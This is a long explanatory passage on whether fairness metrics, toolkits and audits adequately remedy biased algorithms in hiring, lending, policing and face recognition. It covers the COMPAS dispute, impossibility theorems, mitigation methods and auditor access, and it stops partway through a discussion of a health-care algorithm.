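# Whether audits and fairness toolkits are an adequate remedy for biased algorithms

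## Biased outcomes in hiring, lending, policing and face recognition

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how software treats groups of people, or in how often it errs about them, that critics regard as unjustified. Employers may use software to rank job applicants, banks to decide who gets a loan and at what price, and police to choose which streets to patrol or to identify faces. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer derives the scoring rule from past examples, such as the résumés a company has received. The dispute has centred on racial groups and on women.

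Companies and governments have responded to biased algorithms mainly by measuring bias and trying to reduce it. They use fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups, and fairness toolkits, which are software packages that compute those metrics and offer ways to reduce the differences. They also commission bias audits, in which the system's maker, a paid auditor or an outsider assesses whether it treats groups differently. How suitable these remedies are depends on what went wrong, and the evidence on that is more mixed than the most famous cases suggest.

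### Hiring

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, described programs that an Amazon team had been building since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men (*Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, Recruiter, 2018). Reuters' sources said the tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in a women's chess club. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

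Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the offending terms but could not be sure that they would not find others. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company had given up by early 2017. Bias may not have been the only reason, since the tool was also returning results almost at random, according to Arab News' version of the Reuters story (2018). The case is good evidence of how this kind of bias arises, but it doesn't show how large the bias is, because no outsider has measured the tool.

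Researchers can test today's systems much more thoroughly. Many employers now use large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, to assess résumés, and anyone with access to a model can run thousands of invented candidates through it. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a sign of identity, usually the name, and count the callbacks. In the largest recent experiment of this kind, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They found that, within the same employer, applications with distinctively White names received callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

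Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used that design to test fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States, created four pairs of candidates for each, and asked every model to say yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. That gave 24,024 Black–White pairs per model. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, approved White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named ones. It gave both candidates the same answer in all but 1,396 pairs, and in 953 of those it favoured the White-named candidate.

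No later model showed a significant gap in that direction. Nine of the thirteen approved Black-named candidates more often, by as much as 3.01 points, although two of those nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct the models after their initial training caused the reversal, though they did not test this. They regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

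Gao and colleagues tested only one decision, and they used bare models with a short instruction rather than the products vendors sell, so their results do not show that LLMs no longer disadvantage women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries instead. They gave each model 2,484 public résumés in twelve versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and had it play both an ordinary recruiter and a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less consistent.

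Part of that gap comes from wording. The male versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the female ones adjectives like "empathetic", on the theory that people describe men and women this way. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same adjectives, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an audit of six models that anyone can download, found that assertive language in a job posting lowered female candidates' scores and that communal language partly undid the penalty. The size and even the direction of the bias therefore depend on the model, the question and the surrounding text, so finding no bias in one test is weak evidence that another would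 find none.

### Lending

Two terms from US lending law recur throughout the debate. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a bank demands higher incomes of Black applicants. Disparate impact is the idea that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a bank that refused all small mortgages might shut out buyers in cheaper, mostly Black neighbourhoods, and would then have to show that the rule served a real business need.

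*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examined the prices of mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Someone other than the lender bears most of the default risk on these loans, so that risk gives lenders little reason to charge one borrower more than another of equal risk. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, which Bartlett and colleagues estimated cost them more than $450 million a year in total. Online lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, showed much the same gap as traditional lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and a smaller gap on some FHA loans. The 2019 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues had found no discrimination by online lenders in loan approvals.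 Automation seems to have removed some of the bias but left some of it in prices.

Denials are where the argument has been fiercest. Martinez (2021), in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, an analysis for the American news outlet The Markup, examined 2.43 million applications for conventional home loans in 2019. The statistical model held constant income, loan size, the ratio of debt to income and other factors, 17 variables in all with race among them. Lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as similar White ones, 1.7 times for Native American, 1.5 times for Asian and Pacific Islander and 1.4 times for Latino applicants. (Strictly these are ratios of odds, which run somewhat higher than ratios of probabilities.)

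The Mortgage Bankers Association called the analysis flawed because it left out credit scores and credit histories. The government collects the scores but withholds them from the public file for privacy reasons. Martinez replied that the federal consumer finance regulator, which can see the scores, had still found higher denial rates for people of colour at the same score. Julia Angwin, then The Markup's editor, conceded in *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) that the public data include lenders' final decisions but not the underwriting software's recommendations.

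Economists with access to the confidential file have since tested the lenders' objection, and it largely holds up. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, covering a broader set of loans than Martinez's. Lenders turned down 18% of Black applicants, 9 percentage points more than White ones. The gap fell to 4.3 points after accounting for the software's recommendation, and to 2 after also accounting for credit scores, debts and other details. Even those 2 points probably overstate disparate treatment. The software cannot use race or neighbourhood, yet it was less likely to recommend Black applicants than White applicants who looked identical in the file. This is presumably because it used information, such as cash reserves, that the economists lacked.

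Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used similarly detailed data on almost all US applications but found the results less reassuring, calling the remaining gaps in approval and pricing "economically meaningful". Still, most of the raw gap in denials reflects differences in applicants' finances. Bhutta and colleagues add that those differences may result from discrimination elsewhere, for instance in the labour market. They also calculate that if lenders had followed the race-blind software, the gap between Black and White applicants would still have been about 9 points. Better data cannot settle whether to call that gap bias.

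The same question arose about women in November 2019, when a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind Apple's credit card, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cleared the bank of unlawful discrimination. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, because only one of them had signed the mortgage or held several cards. The department did fault the bank for poor customer service and for telling customers too little about its decisions. It also warned against reading the result as proof that access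 to credit is equal.

### Policing

PredPol was among the most widely used crime-prediction programs in the United States. A police department supplied crime reports, and the program used the time, place and type of past incidents to predict where the next ones would occur. It marked these places on a map as boxes 500 feet square. The company told officers to "get in the box" when they had time to spare. It argued that the program could not raise the usual civil rights problems because it used no data on race.

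Outsiders could not examine the crime-prediction software's output until reporters found it on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021) and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 US police agencies. In each jurisdiction, they compared the 5% of census areas with the most predictions to the jurisdiction as a whole. These areas typically hold 600 to 3,000 people. The most targeted areas had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the whole jurisdiction in 32 of the 38, and the least targeted areas had a higher share of White residents in 28. One area of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, received 12,187 predictions in under two years, although the company behind the software said that the police there had been misusing it.

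In The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, answered that the program mirrored reported crime and sent help to the neighbourhoods most at risk. The company's founders had already calculated in 2018 that in Indianapolis the program would have sent Latino residents two to four times as many patrols as White residents. They also devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. The company declined to adopt it because, in MacDonald's view, it would have reduced protection for the worst-hit areas. That defence depends on the predictions being accurate. The Markup's *Prediction: Bias* series later reported that fewer than 1% of them came true in Plainfield, New Jersey.

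However, the leaked data do not show what officers did with the predictions, and almost no agency would say. In the 11 places that released arrest records, arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not the program had predicted a crime that day. The Markup established that the program targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but not that it changed how police behaved there.

### Face recognition

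Face recognition software identifies people by comparing their faces with stored photographs, while face analysis software guesses traits such as sex or age. *Gender Shades* (2018), the study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that drew attention to bias in the field, tested face analysis. They gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use, and had software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ label each face male or female.

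Overall, the products identified people's sex correctly about 88% to 94% of the time, but error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Comparing results only by sex or only by skin tone would not have shown the full gap, which is why later audits often report combined groups. The Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded, speaks of "inadvertent negligence" by the companies. A later re-test of the same products found smaller gaps. *Gender Shades* did not measure false matches to a suspect's photograph, a different kind of error that can lead to a wrongful arrest.

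### Where bias enters

The simplest source of bias is the choice of examples a system learns from. The CVs Amazon's system learned from came mostly from men. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of face photographs and 86% of another. Developers can often fix this by gathering more photographs or CVs from underrepresented groups.

More data of the same kind will not help if the system predicts the wrong thing. Police want to know where crime will happen, but PredPol learned from crime reports, and in 2020 victims reported only 40% of violent crimes and under a third of property crimes, according to federal figures that The Markup cites. White victims of violence report less often than Black or Latino ones, and richer people less often than poorer ones, so even a perfect forecast of reports would give a skewed picture of crime.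 COMPAS, a reoffending score long disputed in US courts, has a similar weakness because court records show rearrests rather than reoffending.

Deleting race and sex from the data does not prevent discrimination, though developers used to think it would. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that other features, the pieces of information that go into the score, act as proxies, which means they carry the same information indirectly. The name of a women's college is a proxy for sex, and in a segregated city an address is a proxy for race. Credit scores are harder to classify because they correlate with race but also predict repayment, so some people consider them a proxy and others a legitimate risk factor.

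Changing the threshold, the score above which a system approves or flags someone, can widen a gap between groups without any change to the model. Suppose that two groups of borrowers have average credit scores of 740 and 700, about the difference that Bhutta and colleagues found between White and Black applicants, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60. A lender that requires 620 rejects about 2% of the higher-scoring group and 9% of the lower. If it requires 680, it rejects 16% and 37%. These figures are invented, but Bhutta and colleagues found that many lenders do set stricter standards than the government's software requires, and questioned whether lenders always need to when the government carries most of the risk.

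Finally, some problems come from how people use a score, and changing the model would not prevent them. Mortgage underwriters in the same study were somewhat more likely to overrule the software to reject minority applicants, and to approve White ones, than the applicants' finances could explain. Four police agencies used PredPol to predict drug crimes, although the company advised against this because officers have so much discretion over drug arrests.

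### Four views of the remedy

People who know this record well disagree about what it shows. Those who consider metrics, toolkits and audits adequate argue that engineers can inspect and correct a model far more easily than anyone can correct a prejudiced loan officer. Advocates of regulation reply that these remedies work only when the auditor is independent and the audit compulsory, because a company that examines itself can choose what to look for. Structural critics think the remedies will fail unless institutions change who decides whether and how to use a system, what it is for, and who answers for the harm. Some sceptics argue that the remedies rest on a mistaken idea of bias, since a gap between groups does not prove bias on its own and may reflect real differences in credit risk, crime or qualifications.

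## How fairness metrics, toolkits and audits work

The simplest fairness metrics require only each person's group and the system's decision about them. Others also require knowing whether the decision was right, information that is often missing. A bank, for example, learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

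In hiring, the usual starting point is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom a system recommends or approves. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. If a system recommends 50 of 100 White applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is:

impact ratio = 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

The 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring tests include a rule of thumb for this ratio, called the four-fifths rule. Enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to draw scrutiny (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). An employer whose test falls below that threshold can still defend it by showing that it relates to the job and serves a business need.

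The ratio is unreliable when there are few applicants. If the system recommends 10 of 20 White applicants and 7 of 20 Black ones, the ratio is again 0.70, but three more recommendations would have closed the gap. Analysts therefore add a significance test, which divides the gap in selection rates by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the system treated the groups alike, z would reach 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. With 100 applicants in each group, z is 2.15, so the gap is statistically significant. With 20 in each, z is 0.96, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

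Under the regulation, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the gap matters both statistically and in practice. For example, with 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 47% give a ratio of 0.94, well above 0.8, but the z-score of 4.2 is statistically significant, so someone has to judge whether a gap of three percentage points matters in practice.

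The result also depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model trained for each position decided whether to recommend them. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. US guidelines, however, apply the test to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, even after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact. The true figures could differ somewhat, because only 40% of applicants had stated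 their race.

Many developers now use the four-fifths rule or a significance test as a design target. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out that this changes the test's purpose, because courts use such tests after the fact to decide whether a practice deserves a closer look. Designing to the test can go wrong because equal selection rates, which computer scientists call demographic parity or statistical parity, do not guarantee good decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) observe in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a company could pick the best candidates from one group and unqualified ones from another and still satisfy the metric. This could happen without ill intent if the company had little data on the second group. And if the groups differ in, say, how often they repay loans, even a flawless predictor would fail the metric.

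The rule's legal future is uncertain. In an opinion of 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The opinion states executive policy and does not by itself change the law, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind them in November 2026 with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review, although other agencies could continue to apply them. New York City's audit law would still require impact ratios after the federal guidelines were rescinded.

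### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates suit hiring better than criminal justice, where few people would want a risk score to flag equal shares of every group regardless of who reoffends. Metrics for risk scores usually compare errors. They became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a Northpointe product that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

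ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which came out in May 2016, is also a good example of an audit by outsiders. The news organisation obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them by name and date of birth to court records, and checked which defendants faced a new charge within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a flag. These were the results for Black and White defendants:

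| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, no flag | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flag | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, no flag | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flag | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system wrongly flags as having it:

false positive rate = wrongly flagged people ÷ all people who did not reoffend

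COMPAS's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags, was 44.9% for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23.5% for White defendants (349 out of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the system fails to flag, was lower for Black defendants, at 28.0% compared with 47.7% for White defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as their White counterparts.

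Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong metric. A judge looking at a flag does not know who will reoffend, and wants to know how far to trust the flag. Among flagged defendants, 63% of Black people and 59% of White people went on to reoffend, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for both. The technical name for this share is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = correctly flagged people ÷ all flagged people

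Some critics also objected that a score of 5 was too low to count as a flag. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that a large gap in error rates remained at a much higher threshold. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious problem in ProPublica's data, which included too many reoffenders and so gave an overall reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake also distorted the positive predictive values. It had little effect on the false positive rates, because those are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

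The two sides relied on different fairness metrics, each of which requires some probability to be equal across groups. In the table, P(A given B) means the share of people with B who also have A.

| Metric | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(flag) |
| Equal false positive rates | P(flag given no reoffence) |
| Equalized odds | P(flag given no reoffence) and P(flag given reoffence) |
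| Predictive parity | P(reoffence given flag) |
| Calibration | P(reoffence given score s), for every score s |

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. They also proposed a looser version, equal opportunity, for decisions such as lending. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, but sets no requirement for those who would default.

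A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, although COMPAS came close to satisfying both for Black and White defendants. Suppose that half of the people with a score of 7 reoffend, and four-fifths of those with a 10, whatever their group. If most flagged people in one group have 10s and most in another have 7s, a larger share of the first group's flagged members will reoffend.

ProPublica also found a failure of roughly this kind that got much less attention. Among defendants labeled high-risk, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who assumed the label meant the same risk for both sexes would therefore overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

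### Why a score cannot satisfy every metric

Both sides could be right about COMPAS because their metrics conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a system assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 300 in the second. It catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It then wrongly flags 40% of the people in the first group who don't reoffend, but only about 17% of those in the second.

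In the first group, the system catches 300 reoffenders. These make up 60% of its flags, so it flagged 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. The group has 500 people who did not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 ÷ 500, or 40%. In the second group, the system catches 180 reoffenders and flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly. Of the 700 people in this group who did not reoffend, it therefore flagged about 17%. The system catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable, yet people who did not reoffend were more than twice as likely to be flagged if they were in the first group.

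Chouldechova puts this into a single equation. If p is the group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who reoffend, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value, then:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any system. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR, except in trivial cases such as a system that never raises a false alarm. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Because Northpointe's flags were about equally reliable for both groups, some gap in error rates was unavoidable.

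A developer can choose which metric shows the gap between groups but cannot eliminate the gap. In the example, the developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% by flagging far fewer of its members. If 60% of flags are still to be correct, the system will catch only 26% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60% in the other group. Alternatively, a better system might catch 60% of the first group's reoffenders while wrongly flagging only 17% of those who don't reoffend. That would satisfy equalized odds, but flags would now be correct 78% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, so judges would have reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

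Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability, without any threshold. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not reoffend. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

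The core of the proof is short. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate p. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of everyone else. Then, in each group:

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

If x and y are the same in both groups, only one value of p solves the equation, so the groups must have the same base rate. The exception is perfect prediction, where all reoffenders score 1 and everyone else scores 0. The equation then reduces to p = p, which holds for any base rate.

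Aiming for approximate fairness doesn't avoid the problem either. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem also covers human judges, since it holds however the scores are produced. It doesn't determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one.

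Chouldechova shows how the choice can affect defendants. If every flagged defendant spent ten months longer in jail, then at ProPublica's false positive rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.1 months more than White defendants (ten months times the 21-point gap). If a flag led to a place on a job training scheme instead, the same gap would have a very different effect. If police are quicker to arrest Black people, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a calibrated score will reproduce that part.

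### What fairness toolkits do

A fairness toolkit automates these calculations. The best-known ones are free, open-source packages for programmers. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and the University of Chicago's Aequitas both appeared in 2018, and Fairlearn began at Microsoft. The user supplies a table listing each person's group, the system's decision and, where known, the actual outcome. The toolkit computes selection rates, error rates and other metrics for each group and shows the gaps between groups.

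The packages differ mostly in emphasis. Aequitas started as an audit tool, and its reports show which groups fall outside a tolerance that the user sets. AI Fairness 360 has a large collection of metrics and mitigation methods, the latter being changes to the data, training or threshold meant to shrink a measured disparity. Fairlearn can break results down by combinations such as race and sex, which would have revealed the errors on darker-skinned women that *Gender Shades* reported. Users of all three still have to decide which groups to compare, which metric suits the purpose and how large a gap is acceptable.

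Fairness toolkits are part of a larger market for AI auditing tools. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 of these tools and interviewed 35 people who audit AI. They found many tools for evaluating systems but far fewer that help auditors discover harms, explain their results or press for changes.

### Three ways to reduce a measured gap

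Developers can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, they can reweight the data so that some examples count for more than others. In the standard method, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised and AI Fairness 360 includes, the weight of an example depends on its group and its label, the outcome that the model learns to predict:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) ÷ share of people with both

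For example, a company might have data on 100 past applicants, half of them women, with a positive label for the 50 it hired. If sex and hiring were unrelated, 25 of the applicants would be women with positive labels. If there are only 15, each of those women gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.15, or 1.67. The 35 men with positive labels each get 0.25 ÷ 0.35, or 0.71. Rejected women also get 0.71 each, and rejected men 1.67. Each of the four groups then counts as 25 people, so there is no link between sex and hiring in the weighted data.

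Reweighting is simple and works with most training methods, and the finished model doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input. It doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, though, because the model still learns from features that differ between men and women. It also doesn't correct individual labels. If the company wrongly rejected a woman, the data still list her as a rejection, but with less weight.

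During training, developers can add a constraint. Ordinary training looks for the scoring rule with the fewest errors. Constrained training looks for the rule with the fewest errors among those that keep a chosen gap below a limit, for example:

minimise errors, subject to |selection rate of men − selection rate of women| ≤ 0.05

One of Fairlearn's methods does this by training a model repeatedly, changing the weights of the examples after each round until the gap is small enough. A tighter limit usually reduces accuracy, and the developer decides how large a reduction to accept.

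In a study funded by the vendor pymetrics, researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that it had used constraints of this kind in training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless found adverse impact among real applicants for many positions. A likely reason is that a constraint applies only to the data the developer has at the time. Pymetrics trained each model on data from at least 50 of the employer's current staff and on random profiles from its own database, and applicants for a particular job may resemble neither group.

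After training, developers can change the decision threshold without changing the model. In the earlier lending example, a lender requiring a credit score of 680 rejected 16% of one group and 37% of the other. Lowering the requirement to 640 for the second group would reduce its rejection rate to 16%.

Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose such thresholds to meet equal opportunity or equalized odds while losing as little accuracy as possible. Their method needs only the scores, the groups and past outcomes, so a company can apply it to a model that it bought and cannot retrain. One threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity, but equalized odds may also require some random decisions. A lender might approve everyone in a group who scores above 700, reject everyone below 660, and draw lots for those in between. The random draw deliberately makes decisions less accurate for the group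 that the model predicts better, because moving a threshold cannot improve the model's predictions for the other group. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the lender then bears the cost of poor predictions and has a reason to gather better data.

However, separate thresholds raise a legal problem because they look like disparate treatment. The system has to know each person's group when it makes a decision, and it treats people with the same score differently because of their group. Since 1991, US law has expressly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on hiring tests by race or sex. Reweighting and constraints avoid separate cut-offs, but they still use race or sex to build the model.

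### Who audits, and what they can see

Developers who audit their own systems have the best access. They can examine the training data, ask the engineers what they intended, and fix problems before release. But they can also choose what to test and withhold the results. Ojewale and colleagues warn that internal audits may give false assurance, which critics call audit-washing. A hired outside auditor is somewhat more independent and often gets good access by contract, but the client usually sets the audit's scope and pays for it.

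Outsiders such as journalists and academics can ask questions a company might not welcome, but they have to get the data themselves. ProPublica relied on Florida's open-records law, and The Markup could analyze PredPol's predictions only because someone had left them on an unsecured server. Bommasani and colleagues got their data from pymetrics, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto their findings. Such agreements are rare and depend on the company's willingness.

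An auditor's access affects what an audit can detect at least as much as who the auditor is. An auditor who has the system's outputs and knows which group each person belongs to can calculate impact ratios. Calculating error rates and calibration also requires data on later outcomes. These figures show what happened to real people, but not why. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests of this kind cannot always distinguish between situations that most people would judge differently. For example, two lenders could have identical tables of approvals and repayments even though one relied on income and the other used neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

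Matched test cases, like those in the résumé experiments on language models, come closer to identifying what causes a disparity. They change only the name or another signal, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from that signal. Auditors can use this method without inside access, as long as they can submit applications. But it misses disparities that arise from real differences between applicants. A model that penalises gaps in employment would treat a man and a woman with identical résumés alike, but would still reject more women if women take more career breaks.

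An auditor who can also examine the data and the model can look for such proxies, check whether the labels measure the right thing, and find out which features drive the gap. They can train other versions to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Few outsiders get this much access. Even with it, an audit of one employer cannot show what happens to people across the market. Because pymetrics screened applicants for many employers, Bommasani and colleagues could follow the same people from job to job. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from the company's models, a larger share than chance would predict.

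Auditors also learn little from model access about how people use a score. Some pymetrics clients split the recommended candidates into two or more tiers, and an auditor who checked only the model's yes-or-no recommendations would miss any disparity between those tiers. To measure such disparities, the auditor needs the employer's records of whom it interviewed and hired.

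## The case that correcting the algorithm is an adequate remedy

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan argues in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), a New York Times column, that discrimination by software is far easier to deal with than discrimination by people. For a 2004 study, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job adverts with invented résumés and found that White-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks. They worked for months before they had any data, and the result did not show which firms discriminated or how to change them. His later study of a hospital algorithm needed only statistical analysis of existing records, and the researchers soon had a prototype of a fairer version.

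In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) accept that algorithms can discriminate, but argue that the discrimination comes from a few choices people make when they build a system, and that investigators can find and change those choices. Two of the group had earlier helped prove that a risk score cannot satisfy every fairness metric at once.

Makers of fairness toolkits work on the same assumption, though some make more modest claims for it. In *Fairlearn*, which introduced Microsoft's toolkit, Bird, Dudík and colleagues (2020) wrote that nobody can fully "debias" a system and that the goal is to reduce harm as much as possible.

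### Why an algorithm may be easier to correct than a person

The argument compares the algorithm with the human decision it replaces. If a court drops a biased risk score, a judge decides without it, and the judge may not do better. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reviews evidence of inconsistency and bias in judges' decisions. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth, although they saw similar cases. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. One study in the review attributes around two-thirds of the gap between Black and White release rates to racial discrimination.

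Discrimination can be easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person, who may lie or may not know why they chose as they did. An investigator can change one feature of an applicant and run the algorithm again. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system contains two programs. The trainer takes past data and a goal, such as finding the salespeople who will bring in the most revenue, and produces the screener, which scores applicants. Reading the screener's code usually reveals little. But an investigator who has the trainer and its data can change the goal, the inputs or the training method one at a time and see how much of the disparity each accounts for. The remaining disparity reflects differences that arose elsewhere, for example in schools.

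If an employer's screening algorithm is given the high school each applicant attended but not their grades, it will tend to score Black applicants lower, because American schools remain segregated and Black pupils attend worse ones on average. Adding grades would allow the algorithm to identify applicants who did well at a weak school. A similar flaw in a recruiter's reasoning would be much harder to find.

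Developers can also estimate the tradeoffs of a correction. A college that wants to admit more minority students can calculate how far average first-year grades would fall at each level of minority admissions, and then decide how large a drop to accept. Finally, a corrected model applies the correction to everyone it scores. Training staff to overcome implicit bias has a modest effect at best, according to Mullainathan, whereas a company can update its software everywhere at once, although any flaw in the update would spread just as fast.

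Some corrections may require giving the model data on people's race. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of White residents are. A model without data on race has to treat every past arrest as equally strong evidence of risk, while a model with that data could learn to give less weight to arrests of minority residents. This works only if the outcome the model predicts is free of the same bias, so missed court dates would be a safer target than new arrests. Using race this way may also count as disparate treatment, and Ludwig and Mullainathan regard that as a flaw in laws written for human decision-makers.

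### The health-care algorithm

The strongest evidence for this view comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score that helps hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The hospital they studied used a system that automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. Black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

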